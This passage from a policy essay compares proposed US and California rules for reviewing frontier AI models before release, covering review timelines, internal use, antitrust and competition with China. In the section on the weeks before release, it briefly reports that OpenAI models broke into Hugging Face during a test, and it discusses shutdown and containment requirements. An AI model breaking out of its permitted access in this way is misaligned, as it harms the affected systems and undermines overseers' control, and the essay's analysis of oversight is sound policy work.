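Senators negotiating a separate bipartisan bill that month considered going further by letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Everett and Gold reported that by the end of the month it was unclear whether the senators could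 even introduce a bill before the election.

Under a full licensing system, a developer can't sell a model until the government approves it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such a system in 2025. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the Energy Department would test advanced systems and keep them off the market until they met its safety criteria. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) also lists giving Congress data for later regulation as a purpose of the testing, so the bill includes some planned adaptation.

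The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July 2026 after their June draft, is closer to the state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size. The sponsors' summary, as Ripon Advance reports it, mentions no waiting period.

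On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a stricter bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stronger rules. Kornbluh, who supports the bill, says government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use.

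Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed hazard levels for AI, similar to those for laboratories, where studying Ebola requires sealed suits and airlocks but studying harmless bacteria requires little more than a sink and a lab coat. In Kelly's framework, as Kornbluh summarizes it, federal agencies and national laboratories would sort AI by how much it could contribute to mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and would set safeguards for each level. This is an if-then rule in which the government defines both the condition and the response. The agencies would have six months to publish the standards, which seems optimistic given how long Europe's standards bodies have taken.

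A new expert report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommends that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers. Developers would have to prove that they can shut a model down, and the state could order a shutdown. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to decide what to do with the report.

| Proposal | Check on the model | Can officials stop a release? | Internal use | Status, early December 2026 |
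|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Energy Department testing | Yes | Approval is tied to the market | Not passed |
| Warner, July 2026 | NSA access 21 days ahead | No | Access is tied to release | Not passed |
| Warner, September 2026 | Government access 45 days ahead | Access, not approval, is the core duty | Access is tied to release | Blocked in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits | No approval step in the summary | June draft required risk reports | Not passed |
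| SAFE AI Act | Testers assigned by the government | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, if the use is broad | Outline only |
| Kelly's framework | Safeguards for each hazard level | Depends on the standards | Could apply from the start | Framework only |
| California expert report | Continuous oversight by licensed auditors | State could order a shutdown | Probably | Recommendation only |

Any federal bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again.

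### A 45-day review of a model released every three months

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and spends 30 days on its own final tests. Now suppose a law adds a 45-day government review.

If the review starts on the same day as the developer's tests, the model comes out 45 days after it is finished instead of 30, so the law delays it by 15 days. If the review starts only after those tests end, the model comes out after 75 days, a delay of 45. Either way, the company still releases a model every 90 days, because it trains the next model while officials review the current one.

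The delay grows when the review finds a problem. Fable 5 spent 18 days under export controls while Anthropic fixed its safeguards and the government reached a decision. If a fix takes that long and the law then requires another full review, the model comes out 138 days after it was finished.

| Design | Days from finished model to release | Days added by the law | Growth in time horizons during the added days |
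|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests only | 30 | 0 | None |
| Review beside the tests | 45 | 15 | About 10% |
| Review after the tests | 75 | 45 | About 33% |
| Review after the tests, one fix, second full review | 138 | 108 | About double |

The last column uses METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. In the last row, the next model is finished 48 days before the old one comes out, so the developer might reasonably skip the old one. A law could avoid this by limiting the second review to the fix. If that review took ten days, the total would fall from 138 days to 103.

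If the review runs alongside the developer's tests, the developer will still be changing the model during those 30 days, so officials may approve a slightly different version from the one the public gets. They would need a rule about which changes must be reported and checked again. With Warner's 21 days, a review that ran alongside the tests would add no delay, but officials would have less than half as long to look for dangers.

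Reviews also need enough staff. Five developers on this schedule would have an average of two and a half reviews under way at once. With ten specialists on each, the reviews would occupy 25 people, more than half of the 40 that the American testing center could afford if it bought no computers.

### The weeks before release

A review also extends the period when only the company can use the model. In the example, that period grows from 30 days to as many as 75, even if nothing goes wrong. A law that covers only release could therefore keep a powerful model private for longer while the company's staff use it to build the next one.

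Some of the proposals deal with this. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have required large developers to confidentially report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included ARI (2026), Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

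Among the federal bills, the SAFE AI Act would go furthest toward this, but much depends on what counts as "broad" internal use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a test run by one team may not count. If it doesn't, the review would come too late for the kind of incident that Jacobs cites in support of the bill. Biosafety rules don't have this gap because they apply as soon as a laboratory has the virus. Containment rules based on Kelly's hazard levels could similarly begin as soon as early tests suggest that a model belongs in a high level.

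### Competition with China

The most common objection in Washington is that Chinese developers won't wait for American officials, so China will catch up if the United States delays its models.

If American models are six months ahead, a 45-day review would cut the lead among models on the market by about a quarter. This would be a one-time reduction, and it wouldn't affect the lead inside the laboratories, where training would continue. The military could use a model while officials reviewed it. Release also helps competitors, because they can learn from a model's answers. Kornbluh notes that Chinese labs have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models.

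The objection is much stronger against rules on internal use. If a developer's researchers can't use a new model until a tester approves it, the next model will come later too, and those delays do add up. So the rules that best cover the period before release could also set a developer back the most in a race. Supporters can reply that theft of a model would give a rival the whole lead at once, so containment and security rules may protect the lead more than they reduce it. That seems right for security rules but is less clear for a general approval step, which would need a short deadline.

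Unpredictable decisions may do more damage than a fixed wait, because a company can plan for a 45-day delay but not for a letter that arrives three days after launch. In August 2026, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration was handling new models from Anthropic and OpenAI erratically and judging them by opaque standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

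### Large companies and small agencies

Critics also worry that compulsory review will protect the largest companies from competition. If a review costs $5 million in staff time, that is 1% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and half for one that brings in $10 million. But a company that small is unlikely to be training a frontier model from scratch, and the FRONTIER Act would vary duties by size. The largest developers could still gain an advantage if they help write the tests and the tests then suit the way they already build models.

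A government agency may not have the expertise to judge a model. Warner's choice of the NSA makes sense for cyberattacks, since the agency employs people who break into computers, but it is a less obvious source of expertise in biology. Kelly would spread the work across several agencies, which would bring in more kinds of expertise but also require more people to agree.

A law also has to settle what happens when a weak agency runs out of time. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had approved it. Patients were safer from bad drugs, but a slow FDA could now keep good ones from them for years.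 In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews, and approvals became much faster.

For AI, a reasonable compromise would be to let companies release most models if the review deadline passes without a decision, but require approval for models in the highest hazard level. An understaffed agency would then delay only the few models that could do the most harm. Fees could pay for more staff, as they did at the FDA, although an agency that depends on fees from a handful of companies may become too lenient with them.

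A delay also makes people wait for a model that would help them, but a law can let hospitals, power companies and other defenders use it during the review. In the example with parallel testing, everyone else would wait an extra 15 days.

### Agreements to slow down

Developers could avoid the need for a law by agreeing to delay releases, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to hold back products looks a lot like one. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because cheap engineering would be dangerous.

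On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it. But it gives company lawyers a good reason to keep their clients out of private talks about release dates.

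Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since an exemption for "safety" could also cover an agreement to keep prices high.

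A review required by law largely avoids the antitrust problem. Companies aren't conspiring when they each obey the same statute, and American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask Congress to pass one. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore lobby together for a 45-day wait much more safely than they can agree to one. A company may also decide alone to delay its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

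### Open models from abroad

An American review can't stop a developer in China from publishing a powerful model's weights online. Congress could bar American cloud companies and hosting sites from offering an unreviewed model, which would keep it out of most businesses, but a determined criminal could still get it. If foreign open models are less than a year behind American ones, reviewing American models can delay the wide spread of a dangerous capability by months but can't prevent it.

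Those months have some value if people use them to fix the weaknesses a review finds. If a review shows that a model can break into a common type of hospital software, hospitals have limited time to fix it, because an open model with the same skill will probably follow. Hospitals need to know about the findings to act on them, so much of the benefit is lost if the review stays classified.

An American developer may also defend a release by pointing to open models already available. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) partly rules out this defense. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore defend an answer about explosives by pointing to a textbook, but not to another company's chatbot. This stops companies from using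 one risky release to justify the next. However, it could also keep a useful American model off the market when a foreign model with the same dangers is free to download.
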